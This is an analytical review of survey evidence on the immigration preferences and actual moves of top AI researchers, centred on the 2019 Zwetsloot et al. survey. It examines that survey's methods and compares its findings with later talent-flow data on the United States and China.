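# Survey evidence on the immigration preferences of top AI researchers

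## Who was surveyed, and how

Several countries compete for people who can do artificial intelligence research, and immigration rules are one of the tools they compete with. The subject matters a good deal to the United States, which draws much of its talent from abroad. Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers*, put the foreign-born share at about half of the US AI workforce and two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes. (In a later paper the same team applies the "half" to people with AI degrees, not people in AI jobs, so the workforce figure is a rough one.)

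The report is based on a survey from the autumn of 2019. Public CVs and conference papers had already given analysts a fair picture of where AI researchers had moved, but a CV does not show why a person moved or where they would like to go next. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, asked AI researchers such questions, but only those with doctorates from US universities. The 2019 survey asked researchers in 27 countries.

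Five people wrote the report. Remco Zwetsloot worked at CSET and Baobao Zhang held a postdoctoral fellowship at Cornell. Markus Anderljung and Allan Dafoe worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Michael Horowitz directed Perry World House, a global affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The Oxford centre and Perry World House published the report together in January 2021. In May 2021 the same five, with Noemi Dreksler of the Oxford centre and Lauren Kahn of Perry World House, presented the data again in *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn et al., 2021) at an academic conference on AI and ethics.

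The headline percentages are the same in the report and the conference paper. In both, the United States is the most popular destination, professional opportunity is the most widely shared consideration, and visa trouble is a bigger worry in the United States than in the other countries compared. The report has the fuller table of where respondents live and is more direct about policy. The conference paper has a review of earlier research and most of the statistical detail.

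### The sample

Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, the team emailed 3,030 researchers, and 524 (17%) responded. The questionnaire took a median of 17 minutes, and one respondent in ten won a $250 gift card in a lottery. The team had registered its analysis plan in advance on a public site, the Open Science Framework. Registering a plan makes it harder to find a striking pattern in the data and then claim to have been looking for it. Only a small part of the questionnaire dealt with immigration. The rest covered AI governance, forecasts of AI progress, research norms and job preferences.

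In this survey, a "top AI researcher" is someone with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML, two of the most selective machine learning conferences. Most of the people invited were recent authors. The rest had published at the same conferences in 2015 and had answered a 2016 survey about the future of AI. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) explain in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the companion paper on the governance questions, that they copied the 2016 survey's sampling frame (the list from which a survey draws its participants). The 2016 team had chosen the two conferences because they were the largest widely cited ones of general scope.

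This sampling frame leaves out many people whom a government would count as AI talent. Zhang and colleagues expect it to miss industry researchers who build products, and to favour machine learning over other approaches to AI and theory over application. In the report, Zwetsloot and colleagues say it probably also underrepresents engineers and entrepreneurs. The survey would therefore provide little evidence of whether a country was losing AI engineers because of visa delays.

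The two publications differ on which conferences the recent authors had published at. The report lists NeurIPS 2018 and ICML 2019, in both the main text and the appendix, while the conference paper gives 2018 for both. The companion paper on governance also gives ICML 2018, as does *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, which covers the forecasting questions and gives the dates of the ICML meeting as 10 to 15 July 2018. The 2019 in the report is almost certainly a mistake. It doesn't affect any percentages, but it concerns a large part of the sample. Of the 296 recent authors whose forecasts Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues analysed, 198 had published at ICML and 108 at NeurIPS, including ten who had published at both.

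The forecasting paper also makes the response rate uncertain. It reports 524 responses from 2,652 recent authors (20%) and another 84 from 352 people recontacted from 2016 (24%). These add up to 608 responses from 3,004 people, which does not match 524 from 3,030. If the 84 are part of the 524, the rate among recent authors drops to about 17%. Under any of these readings, at least three-quarters of the people invited did not answer.

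A technical error disclosed in the same paper may matter more. The team sent part of the sample a questionnaire with some questions missing, then sent out a corrected version, which people completed between 10 and 14 March 2020. Neither immigration publication mentions this, so readers cannot tell whether any of the immigration answers date from that week, when COVID-19 was already closing borders. Not all 524 people answered every question, and the governance paper counts anyone who completed "at least some part" of the survey. For the question about destinations, the report's text gives 439 respondents, but the caption of its table gives 434.

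Of the respondents whose country of residence the team knew, 209 lived in the United States, 54 in the United Kingdom, 25 in France, 22 in Canada, 22 in Switzerland and 21 in China. Residence is missing for 72. The conference paper also lists 22 respondents in Germany, but the report's table omits Germany, even though its caption states that no omitted country had more than six.

More respondents took their first degrees in the United States (115) than in any other country, followed by China (84), India (43) and the United Kingdom (23). The number who had studied in China as undergraduates was four times the number working there in 2019. Most were fairly young, with a median first-degree year of 2011, and 91% were men. Of the respondents, 360 worked only in academia and 109 only in industry.

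### The three questions

The *destination question* asked respondents to tick every country to which they had a greater than 25% chance of moving, for work or study, within three years. The options were the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Australia, Singapore, Japan, Canada, South Korea, Israel, France and Switzerland, minus the country where the respondent already lived. Respondents could also write in another country or choose "none of these". The team took the list from studies of where AI researchers most often work, yet Germany is not on it. People could write Germany in, but a text box usually collects fewer answers than a listed option, so the survey is a poor guide to Germany's appeal. The 25% threshold also means the answers don't distinguish someone who sees a 30% chance of moving to Canada from someone who has signed a contract in Toronto.

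The *factors question* asked what matters to respondents when they consider moving to a country where they do not currently work or study. They could tick as many of six factors as they liked:

- immigration difficulties in the country where they live now
- easy immigration, or incentives to move, in the destination country
- friends, family or other personal relations there
- good professional opportunities and environment
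- lifestyle and culture
- the destination's political climate

The last two options were "other" and "none of the above." The team drew the factors from earlier research on skilled migrants and kept the list short to avoid tiring respondents. There was no separate option for pay. Respondents did not have to rank the factors, so the question measures how many people care about a factor but not how much, and one that nearly everyone selects may still decide very few moves.

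The *obstacles question* asked which of seven things, if any, were serious problems for doing high-quality AI research in the country where the respondent worked. Three were about funding: too little from government, too little from companies, and too little for training students. The others were visa and immigration problems facing foreign researchers or students, the lack of a successful start-up ecosystem, a shortage of top researchers and labs, and a political climate unfavourable to AI research. Respondents could also write in a problem or say there were no serious ones. A citizen who had never applied for a visa could tick the visa option, perhaps because a student or co-author could not get one. The answers are therefore judgements about a country's research system and do not measure how many respondents had visa trouble themselves.

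In all three questions the options appeared in random order, which stops whatever stands at the top of a list from collecting extra ticks.

### The people who did not answer

The response rate was 17%, which raises a concern about nonresponse bias, the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. There is no such error if the two groups would give the same answers. If they differ by 10 percentage points on some question, the survey's figure is 8.3 points away from the true share among everyone invited, because 83% of them did not respond.

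To see how similar respondents and nonrespondents were, the team took a random sample of 446 nonrespondents and looked up their backgrounds in public sources such as LinkedIn. It compared the two groups on gender, the regions where they had studied and now worked, type of employer and citation record. One measure was the h-index, the largest number *h* such that a researcher has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each.

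Respondents were more junior than nonrespondents, according to the comparison in the forecasting paper. Their mean h-index was 14.4, against 19.7 for nonrespondents. About 80% worked in academia, against 68%, and 33% were still enrolled in a PhD, against 20%. They also had fewer citations. In the report, Zwetsloot and colleagues describe the groups as closely alike and name only two statistically significant differences, h-index and employment in academia. That matches the team's regression, which estimates the link between each trait and responding while holding the other traits fixed. But it understates the differences in the simple comparison, where PhD enrolment and citations also differ significantly.

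If junior researchers are more willing to move than senior ones, the survey's tilt toward them somewhat overstates how mobile top researchers are. Doctoral students will soon be looking for jobs, often abroad, while a highly cited professor may have a house, children at school and a laboratory to run. Respondents and nonrespondents did not differ significantly by region. North America was home to 54% of respondents and 59% of nonrespondents, Europe to 33% and 28%, and Asia to 12% of both.

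LinkedIn does not record what people think of a country, so the team could not compare attitudes. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledge this in an endnote and note that researchers who dislike the United States or the United Kingdom may have been less inclined to answer a survey from universities in those countries. That would make both destinations look more attractive than they are. Selection by interest in immigration is probably a smaller problem, since only a few of the survey's many questions were about it. No one has measured either effect, and the background check cannot rule them out.

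### Citizenship and sampling error

Researchers' concern about visas depends heavily on their citizenship, which the team did not record. They instead inferred citizenship from the country of each respondent's undergraduate degree, reasoning that most people take their first degree at home. The team counted respondents working outside that country as imputed noncitizens. There were 108 in the United States, 26 in the United Kingdom, 17 in Switzerland, 15 in Canada, and no more than ten in any other country.

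According to the report, earlier studies put the proxy's error rate at 10 to 20% at most, and Zwetsloot and colleagues repeat the upper figure in the conference paper. Mistakes are most likely for Chinese and Indian students, who go abroad for a bachelor's degree more often than others do. A Chinese citizen with a first degree from Michigan who now works in California counts as an American. Such cases would make China look more attractive to Americans and Britons than it is, according to the report, because Chinese citizens are more likely than others to consider moving there. Conversely, someone who came to the United States for a doctorate and has since become a citizen still counts as a noncitizen, even though visa rules no longer apply to them.

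The charts in both publications show 95% confidence intervals. If a survey were repeated 100 times, about 95 of the intervals computed from the samples would contain the true figure. For a share *p* among *n* people, the interval extends about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) on either side of *p*, so halving its width takes four times as many respondents. The table applies this formula to an answer given by half of a country's respondents.

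| Country of residence | Respondents | Imputed noncitizens | Approximate 95% margin around 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 209 | 108 | ±7 points |
| United Kingdom | 54 | 26 | ±13 points |
| Canada | 22 | 15 | ±21 points |
| China | 21 | 10 or fewer | ±21 points |

If the survey reports 50% for Canada or China, the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to about 70%. The survey can show a difference between the United States and the countries with smaller samples when the gap is wide, but it can rarely show differences among those countries.

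The analysis plan replaces missing and "don't know" answers with the overall average. This leaves the average unchanged but adds identical values, which makes some intervals narrower than they should be. The report's table of destinations avoids the problem because it counts only people who answered.

The intervals also treat the respondents as a random sample, although the team invited every recent author and each author chose whether to reply. The error bars therefore don't include any error caused by those choices, and a larger sample with the same response pattern would not have removed it.

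## Where researchers said they might move, and where researchers went

The United States was the survey's most popular destination. Among respondents living elsewhere, 58% put their chance of moving there within three years above 25%. The United Kingdom came second with 35%, and China sixth with 10%. The table's figures on moving come from the report by Zwetsloot and colleagues, and its last column, the share of residents who ticked "none of these", comes from the conference paper.

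| Country | Nonresidents who might move there | Number of such people | All respondents who live there or might move there | Residents who named no destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 58% | 134 | 78% | 37% |
| United Kingdom | 35% | 133 | 43% | 14–17% |
| Canada | 28% | 114 | 31% | 14–17% |
| Switzerland | 25% | 105 | 29% | 14–17% |
| France | 16% | 66 | 21% | 21% |
| China | 10% | 41 | 14% | 14–17% |
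| Germany | not on the list | – | – | 23% |

Singapore drew 8% of nonresidents, Japan and Australia 6% each, South Korea 3% and Israel 2%. Germany was not a listed option, so respondents could only write it in. It might well have ranked high if it had been listed. A 2020 CSET survey of people with AI doctorates from US universities, which Zwetsloot and colleagues cite, found Germany among the most likely destinations.

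Almost exactly as many people ticked the United Kingdom as the United States, but they made up 35% of those who could tick the United Kingdom and 58% of those who could tick the United States. The 209 respondents already in the United States could not tick it, which left about 230 who could, compared with about 385 for the United Kingdom. More than half of those 385 lived in the United States, whose residents were the least inclined to move anywhere, so part of the gap comes from the makeup of the two groups. A fairer comparison would use only people living in neither country, but the published tables don't allow one.

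The 78% for the United States counts all US residents as well as people who might move there. Zwetsloot and colleagues include residents because people who live in a country presumably find it attractive, but 63% of US residents named at least one other country they might move to.

The last column is the survey's closest measure of retention, and the United States again ranks first. Sampling error could explain its lead over Germany, whose figure represents about five people out of 22, but not its lead over the United Kingdom. The comparison may also favor the United States because it was the most popular destination, and only US residents could not choose it.

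Zwetsloot and colleagues split the answers by the country of a respondent's first degree, which they used as a proxy for citizenship. The United States drew between 53% and 84% of each group, and the United Kingdom drew between 23% and 71%. The United Kingdom was especially popular with people who had studied there or in Germany. France and Switzerland appealed mainly to Europeans. Some groups were very small (23 people had British first degrees and 21 had German ones), so the ends of these ranges are unreliable.

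The pattern is much clearer for China: interest in moving there was mostly interest in returning home. Among respondents with Chinese first degrees living outside China, 53% put their chance of moving to China above 25%, compared with about 5% of everyone else.

### What a 25% chance adds up to

If respondents accurately judged their chances of moving, their answers imply at least 175 moves in three years among about 439 people. They ticked listed countries 699 times, or about 1.6 times per person, and each tick meant a chance above 25%. Multiplying 699 by 0.25 gives about 175 expected moves, and written-in countries and chances below 25% would add to that. If nobody moved twice, 175 moves would mean that 40% of the sample had changed country by the autumn of 2022.

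The same calculation for departures from the United States gives a minimum of 0.63 × 0.25, or about 16% of residents (33 of the 209). The minimum number of arrivals is 134 × 0.25, which is also about 33. Because both figures are minimums, subtracting one from the other does not give a forecast. Still, the survey answers are compatible with the United States gaining no researchers on balance, despite its popularity.

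For smaller countries, the arithmetic implies growth that is unlikely within three years. It gives at least 28 arrivals in Canada and at least 26 in Switzerland, when each country had 22 respondents. Even if every respondent in Canada had left, the group there would have grown. Many respondents probably ticked the places they would be happy to move to without working out a probability. Zwetsloot and colleagues also use this looser reading when they write of people who "would consider" moving or who "indicate interest".

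The true number of moves could also be far above the minimum. If each of the 134 people who ticked the United States had a 26% chance of moving there, about 35 would go. If each had a 90% chance, about 121 would.

The threshold can also miss people who are sure to leave. A doctoral student applying for jobs in five foreign countries, with a 20% chance of ending up in each, is certain to leave, but her correct answer is "none of these". The conference paper treats people who gave that answer as having no intention to move, which the question can't establish. A second question, on the chance of leaving the country at all, would have identified those who expected to leave.

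### How far intentions predict moves

Zwetsloot and colleagues end the report by asking for data on what researchers did, to find out how well intentions predict moves. The ideal study would trace the 524 respondents. Without such a study, the evidence comes from other groups.

*Continuity or change?*, a study of moves within Australia that is unrelated to AI, compares people's expectations in a long-running household survey with their later changes of address. In 2019, 7.7% of people had expected to move but did not, 7.1% moved without having expected to, and 79.1% neither expected to move nor moved. The remaining 6% or so expected to move and did. So fewer than half of those who expected to move did so, and more than half of those who moved had not expected to. The totals were still close, with about 14% expecting to move and 13% moving, because the two groups whose expectations were wrong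 were nearly the same size.

A survey can thus be wrong about many individuals and still roughly right about a population. This offers only limited reassurance on the destination question, because moving across Melbourne requires no visa or foreign job offer. Unexpected moves abroad may be too rare to offset all the planned ones that fall through.

The closest match among AI researchers is a study of Chinese scientists in the United States. In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) followed up on a sample from the Global AI Talent Tracker, a study of conference authors that the Paulson Institute, a think tank, first published in 2020. The sample consisted of 675 authors of 175 papers picked at random from the 1,428 that NeurIPS accepted in 2019. Of these authors, 100 had a first degree from a Chinese university and were studying or working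 at a US institution at the time. Sheehan and Zhuang used LinkedIn and personal websites to look up where those 100 people were in 2025.

The study found that 87 of the 100 researchers were still at US institutions, ten were at Chinese ones and three were elsewhere. Of the 87, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdocs. The ten who went to China had disproportionate influence. One of them, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

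The 2019 survey implied more returns to China than Sheehan and Zhuang found. If 53% of Chinese-educated researchers abroad had at least a 25% chance of moving to China within three years, then at least 13% should have moved in that time, and about 25% within six years at the same rate. Sheehan and Zhuang found that 10% had moved. Their sample was 100 people, so sampling error could put the true figure as high as perhaps 17%.

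Several differences between the two groups weaken the comparison:

- The survey's 53% covers Chinese-educated researchers anywhere outside China, while Sheehan and Zhuang followed only those at US institutions. People in Europe or Singapore may have been readier to return.
- Researchers with a high h-index were slightly less likely to answer the survey, and they may also be more settled than others. Sheehan and Zhuang's group did not depend on anyone answering an email.
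- Sheehan and Zhuang classify institutions by the location of their headquarters. A researcher who transferred from Seattle to Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing would still be at a US institution, so the 87 may include a few people who live in China.
- COVID-19 closed borders a few months after the survey, and flights between the two countries remained scarce for years. No respondent could have allowed for that.

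The first two points could explain part of the shortfall, and the pandemic could explain another part. Because of the third, the count may have missed some returns to China, so fewer people may have stayed away than it shows. On balance, the evidence suggests that selecting China in 2019 often meant being open to going back, and that most people who were open to it stayed where they were. This evidence doesn't show whether the British, Canadian or Swiss figures were similarly inflated, and nobody seems to have followed up a comparable group for those countries.

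### How China overtook the United States

A country can keep nearly all its researchers and still lose ground if the next generation goes elsewhere. The latest figures on conference authors fit this pattern. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang continued the Talent Tracker series in the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026. Of the NeurIPS authors they traced, 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States in 2025. In 2022, the United States had 46% and China 27%.

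NeurIPS accepted 5,823 papers by 25,677 authors in 2025, and Ma and Yang traced the careers of more than 10,000 of them, a far larger sample than in earlier editions. The career histories come from OpenReview, the website that handles the conference's submissions (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*). Researchers enter the histories themselves. Ma and Yang processed the histories with AI tools and had people check the results.

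The figures for 2022 are a little uncertain. Sheehan and Zhuang, also writing for Carnegie, put the 2022 shares at 42% for the United States and 28% for China. By their figures, the American share fell by eight points in three years rather than twelve. China's rise is about the same with either set of figures.

The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds* attributes China's lead to Chinese researchers choosing to stay and work at home. They did stay more often. Among authors with Chinese first degrees, the share working in China rose from 57% in 2022 to 69% in 2025. But people with Chinese first degrees also became a larger part of the conference, going from 46% of authors to 57%. Multiplying the two shares gives the portion of all authors who were educated in China and worked there:

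- 2022: 0.46 × 0.57 = 26%
- 2025: 0.57 × 0.69 = 39%

These products account for nearly all of China's 27% and 41%, so very few researchers from other countries worked there. If the share staying in China had remained at 57%, the growth in Chinese-educated authors would have raised the product to about 32%. If the mix of authors at the conference had not changed, the higher rate of staying would also have raised it to about 32%. Each change therefore explains about half of China's rise. The higher rate of staying is a change in migration, while the growth in Chinese-educated authors depends on how many researchers Chinese universities produce and how many of their papers NeurIPS accepts.

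Ma and Yang compare where people took their first degree with where they work now, so the 69% who "stayed" would include anyone who left and came back, such as someone who spent eight years in California and then returned to Beijing.

These figures do not amount to an exodus from the United States. By the same measure, the country kept 89% of its own researchers, ahead of South Korea (77%), China (69%) and Europe (60%). Sheehan and Zhuang put the US share of NeurIPS authors at 59% in 2019, and the conference accepted four times as many papers in 2025 as it did that year. Unless the number of authors per paper fell sharply, the number of NeurIPS authors working in the United States more than doubled even as their share fell. The larger conference also includes a wider range of researchers, so "top AI researcher" is now a less exclusive label than when the survey used it.

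The survey could not have captured much of this change because it went only to people who had published at a leading conference by 2018. It would have missed, for example, a student in Beijing who was still an undergraduate in 2019 and later chose a doctorate at Tsinghua over one at Stanford.

### The "30 to one" comparison

Ma and Yang also give the balance of talent flows between the United States and China as 30 to one, which news outlets have interpreted differently. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026), which reprints a New York Times story, compares 30 Chinese researchers in the United States with one person who made the opposite journey. According to IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026), one researcher moved from the United States to China for every 30 Chinese researchers working in the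 United States. Readers could easily take either version to mean that hardly any Chinese researchers go home.

Ma and Yang's ratio compares where two groups of researchers work at a given time. In 2022, there were 46 Chinese-origin researchers in the United States for every US-origin researcher in China. "Origin" means the country of the first degree, so a Chinese-origin researcher who returns from Boston to Shanghai isn't counted among the US-origin researchers in China. The ratio doesn't measure returns or count moves made in 2025.

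The ratio also depends on the sizes of the two groups. Authors with Chinese first degrees outnumbered those with American ones by 57% to 13%, so if both groups had been equally likely to work in the other country, the ratio would have been about 4.4 to one. The actual ratio was about seven times that, because a Chinese-educated author was about seven times as likely to work in the United States as an American-educated author was to work in China. This fits the survey, in which China had little appeal to people from other countries.

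The study's net figures, a gain of 2,145 researchers for the United States and a loss of 1,729 for China, have a similar limitation because they appear to count moves over whole careers, including those people made decades ago. Subtracting each country's share of first degrees from its share of workplaces, then multiplying the difference by roughly 10,000 authors, gives about the same figures.

### Arrivals in the United States

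Data on recent moves are less favourable to the United States. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of the university's annual AI Index, reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the country has fallen 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. Arrivals were therefore already about 45% below their 2017 level a year earlier. The latest drop may shrink once records include more of the people who have only just moved, but a revision would have to be very large to erase it.

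Even so, the United States had the largest net inflow of the 19 countries in the index, and Stanford HAI still counts more AI talent there than anywhere else. Ma and Yang found more in China, but they counted only the authors at a single conference, while the index covers authors and inventors in general.

In the 2019 survey, more than a quarter of respondents living outside Canada said they might move there within three years, making it the third most popular destination. As a rough comparison, the index's figures for 2025 show more AI researchers and developers leaving Canada than arriving, according to ThePrint, an Indian news site that reported them.

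## What weighs in the decision to move

In the factors question, respondents ticked whatever mattered to them when they considered moving to another country. Zwetsloot and colleagues report these shares:

| Factor | Respondents who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Good professional opportunities and environment | 91% |
| Lifestyle and culture | 79% |
| Political climate of the destination | 66% |
| Personal relations in the destination | 60% |
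| Ease of immigration, or incentives to move there | 47% |
| Current immigration difficulties where they live | 24% |

Professional opportunities came first and lifestyle second in Asia, Europe and North America. Respondents living in Asia were less likely than those elsewhere to tick the political climate (41%, compared with about 66%) and personal relations (36%, compared with about 64%). The Asian group probably had fewer than 50 people, which puts a margin of roughly 14 points on each of its shares, but both gaps are too large for that margin to explain. Neither publication gives a reason for them. People who live where they grew up may have fewer friends and relatives abroad, but the results for Asia are not split by citizenship.

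### Why the shares are not weights

Because respondents did not rank the factors, a decisive one counted the same as a minor one. For example, a researcher with offers from two equally good laboratories, in Zurich and Boston, might pick Zurich because her husband could start work there at once. She would tick ease of immigration, which alone decided between the two cities, but she would also tick professional opportunities, since she would never have considered a bad laboratory.

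The survey question asked only which factors were important, not how important each one was. Yet Zwetsloot and colleagues call professional opportunities and lifestyle "the most important factors" in the report, and in the conference paper's abstract they describe immigration difficulties as "a deciding factor" for around a quarter of respondents. A country's scientific reputation alone can have little effect on whether researchers would move there. In a 2012 survey cited in the conference paper, more than 60% of 2,314 readers of the journal Nature, most of them American and European academics, expected China to have the best biological and physical science by 2020, but only 8% said they would move there.

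Immigration is at the bottom of the table partly because the questionnaire split it over two options, which 24% and 47% of respondents chose. Between 47% and 71% chose at least one of them, depending on how many chose both, which neither publication reports. At 71%, immigration would rank third, ahead of the political climate. The 47% may also include people who care little about visas, because that option also covered incentives to move, which would include relocation grants.

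The 24% has a different problem because it includes citizens, who rarely have immigration difficulties in their own country. Among imputed noncitizens, the share was 40% in the United States (about 43 of 108 people), 31% in Canada (about 5 of 15), 21% in the United Kingdom (about 5 of 26) and 14% in Switzerland (about 2 of 17). The American figure is clearly higher than the Swiss one and only just distinguishable from the British one, but sampling error could easily explain the gap with Canada.

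Even among noncitizens, an unticked box is ambiguous. Zwetsloot and colleagues point out that the respondent may have had no trouble with immigration, or may have had trouble that didn't affect any plans to move.

The question also didn't name a country. A respondent who selected the political climate could have been thinking of China, the United States or Hungary, so the answers cannot explain why so few respondents wanted to move to China.

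### Pay was not an option

Respondents could name pay only by writing it in. Fourteen people wrote in factors. Income and quality of life came up twice, as did health care, while distance from family and friends came up four times and politics or inequality three times. Other respondents who cared about money may have ticked professional opportunities, which the questionnaire illustrated with a job offer from "an attractive organization", or the option that mentioned incentives. The survey therefore cannot rank pay against visas or politics.

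CSET asked about pay at almost the same time. Between November 2019 and January 2020, it emailed 2,325 people who had written AI dissertations at 20 top-ranked US universities, most of them between 2014 and 2018. It received 254 complete responses (11%), and 83% of respondents worked in the United States. Academics were overrepresented, as in the 2019 survey.

*Career Preferences of AI Talent* (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020) found that salary mattered less to respondents than several other features of a job. Between 64% and 70% rated each of four features extremely important: growth opportunities, colleagues and professional culture, the freedom to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half gave salary that rating, and about half gave it to location.

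Respondents also picked up to five factors that had mattered most when they chose their first job after the doctorate. Because of this limit, the results better reflect the relative importance of each factor than those of the 2019 survey, which let respondents tick as many as they liked. Among the 69 international graduates working in the United States, 61% chose salary and benefits, 44% chose immigration and 12% chose being near family and friends. Among the 146 US citizens, the shares were 41%, 0% and 43%.

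More of the foreigners who stayed named pay than named visas. But Aiken and colleagues asked about choosing a job, and many of these graduates may have been comparing employers within the United States. Anyone who had already left because of a visa was missing from the group. The foreigners and the US citizens also did not differ significantly when they rated how much salary would matter in a future job, which weakens the contrast between them.

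*Implications of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine for the international mobility* (2026), a paper on Ukrainian scholars, summarises older research on academics in general, which also found that salary can motivate them to move abroad but is generally not the main factor. The studies it cites for this date from 2005 to 2014, before companies competed for AI researchers nearly as intensely as they do now.

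Newer evidence on pay comes from AI professionals but does not concern migration. In late 2024, the Abu Dhabi AI company G42 and the news outlet Semafor surveyed 750 AI professionals in the United States. IT Brew's *What top AI talent wants* (2025) reports that 70% called job security very important for long-term career satisfaction, 68% a competitive salary and 67% work–life balance. Only 43% were very satisfied with their pay and benefits, according to G42, which has its own interest in hiring such people. The ratings for security, salary and work–life balance are within three points of each other, so the survey doesn't show what people would give up for a higher salary.

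### Why US-trained researchers left

The CSET survey also asked respondents who had left the United States why they left, but there were only 43 of them. In open-ended answers, half mentioned family, including a partner's career, 35% mentioned attractive research opportunities abroad, and 23% mentioned immigration, such as an expired visa or restrictions on a spouse (Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2020, *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*).

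The same people then rated a list of possible reasons. About 60% rated job opportunities abroad as extremely relevant, compared with 57% for family and 33% for the US immigration system. About another quarter rated the immigration system as somewhat relevant.

Like the 24% in the 2019 survey, the 33% is a share of a group that includes people whom visa rules did not affect. The brief's totals imply that about 11 of the 43 leavers were US citizens. If none of them blamed the immigration system, the roughly 14 people who did made up 44% of the noncitizens who left. That is still a smaller share than named jobs or family in the whole group, but with only 32 noncitizens, the order could easily be different in a new sample.

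Many more researchers had trouble with immigration than left because of it. In a survey by Aiken and colleagues, 60% of noncitizens working in the United States reported significant difficulties with its immigration system, compared with 12% of noncitizens working elsewhere (about three of 24). More than three-quarters of those with difficulties in the United States said the experience had made them more likely to leave, though all of them were still there when they answered.

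The CSET figure helps a little in interpreting the unticked boxes in the 2019 survey, where 40% of imputed noncitizens in the United States counted immigration difficulties as a reason to consider moving. If about 60% of them had such difficulties, as in the CSET sample, then some who left the box unticked had difficulties but did not count them as a reason to move. However, the two groups differed, as the 2019 respondents included doctoral students, who may not yet have needed a work visa.

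### Choosing between job offers

In the report, Zwetsloot and colleagues suggest checking their results with a conjoint experiment, a method in which people choose between options that differ in several ways at once. A respondent might see these two invented offers:

| | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|
| City | Toronto | Seattle |
| Laboratory | Well known | Well known |
| Salary | $180,000 | $240,000 |
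| Work visa | Guaranteed | Depends on a lottery |

The respondent picks one of two job offers and then sees another pair, with the features drawn at random each time. So, over many pairs, offers with a guaranteed visa are no better paid than the others and no more likely to come from a famous laboratory. If people still choose them more often, the visa must be the reason.

Suppose respondents choose 60% of offers with a guaranteed visa and 40% of offers with a lottery, and that an extra $60,000 in salary raises an offer's chance of being chosen by 10 percentage points. The guaranteed visa raises that chance by 20 points, so it is worth about as much as an extra $120,000 in salary, assuming each extra dollar has the same effect. Answers to the factors question cannot be used to calculate this kind of exchange rate.

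Asking about hypothetical job offers also separates what people want from what they can get. Ganguli and Gaulé (2020), in *Will the US Keep the Best and the Brightest (as Postdocs)?*, note that students may plan to go home because they failed to find a job in the United States, which a survey of plans would record as a preference for home. In autumn 2017, the researchers asked 1,605 chemistry doctoral students at 54 US institutions to choose between hypothetical postdoctoral positions. They used postdocs partly because these jobs pay similar salaries. Foreign students were 13 percentage points more likely than American students to strongly favour the US university, even after adjustment for department rankings.

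An earlier conjoint study did vary salary. As Ganguli and Gaulé describe it, Zeithammer and Kellogg (2013) presented about 300 Chinese doctoral students at US universities with jobs that differed in pay, location, type of employer and role. They concluded that Chinese graduates tended to stay because American jobs paid much more, not because they preferred living in the United States.

The two studies do not contradict each other, because the chemistry students came from many countries and the foreign university they were offered was often outside their own. But the Chinese result is a reason to worry about the lack of a pay option in the 2019 survey, since 84 of its respondents had first degrees from China. If pay kept many of them abroad, the survey could not have detected it. The salary gap may have changed considerably since 2013, and neither study covered AI. A conjoint experiment would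 not settle how people act either, since choosing a hypothetical job in Seattle does not require moving there.

### Politics and plans to leave the United States

Since early 2025, several surveys have asked scientists about leaving the United States, after the Trump administration cut research funding and took action against foreign students. None sampled AI researchers specifically. Nobody seems to have repeated the 2019 questions, although in the conference paper Zwetsloot and colleagues called for a survey that would follow the same AI researchers over time.

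The most widely quoted figure comes from a Nature poll in March 2025, in which 75% of about 1,650 respondents said they were considering leaving the United States. Among postdocs and doctoral students, 803 of 1,030 (78%) said so, according to Scientific American's *Dozens of countries are trying to lure U.S. scientists abroad*. Nature recruited respondents through its website, newsletter and social media, so people who were angry or worried had more reason to take part. *75% of scientists in US weigh leaving amid Trump 'disruptions to science'* (Rascius, 2025) reports that a Nature editor said the poll was not representative of US researchers. The question also suggested a reason for leaving, because it asked about leaving "following the disruptions to science".

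A survey from the same month produced a much lower figure. Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, wrote to doctoral students and postdocs on a list of 13,240 people in US biomedical laboratories. They had compiled the list for a study of laboratory management, so nobody was on it because of their politics. The 916 who responded (8.3%, by the team's count) rated how likely they were to stay in the United States, both at the time of the survey and six months earlier. The share who were likely or very likely to stay fell from 93% to 72%.

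That leaves 28% who were not confident of staying, compared with the 75% in Nature's poll who were considering leaving. The difference probably comes partly from wording, since a person can consider leaving and still expect to stay, and partly from who chose to answer.

The estimate of a 21-point fall depends on people correctly remembering how they felt in the autumn of 2024. Azoulay and colleagues checked this for 262 respondents they had interviewed before the end of that year and found no sign that people remembered the past too favourably. However, the check covered satisfaction with having done a PhD, not plans to stay in the country. In the Harvard Gazette's *Survey of young researchers raises concerns over future of science in U.S* (2026), Sadun also cautioned that people do not always follow through on their intentions.

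Politics alone doesn't explain the fall either. The team reports that the government terminated or froze nearly $3 billion in research grants in early 2025, and that more than 1,400 international students and scholars lost their visas or immigration status. Professional opportunities, the political climate and immigration difficulties, all factors in the 2019 survey, got worse at about the same time.

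The effect on AI researchers could be smaller, because many can take a job at an American company if a grant disappears, which is harder for a biologist whose laboratory depends on federal money. It could also be larger, because visa trouble may affect a larger share of people in AI. About two-thirds of graduate students in AI-related programmes were born abroad, while 39% of the biomedical respondents had a foreign first degree.

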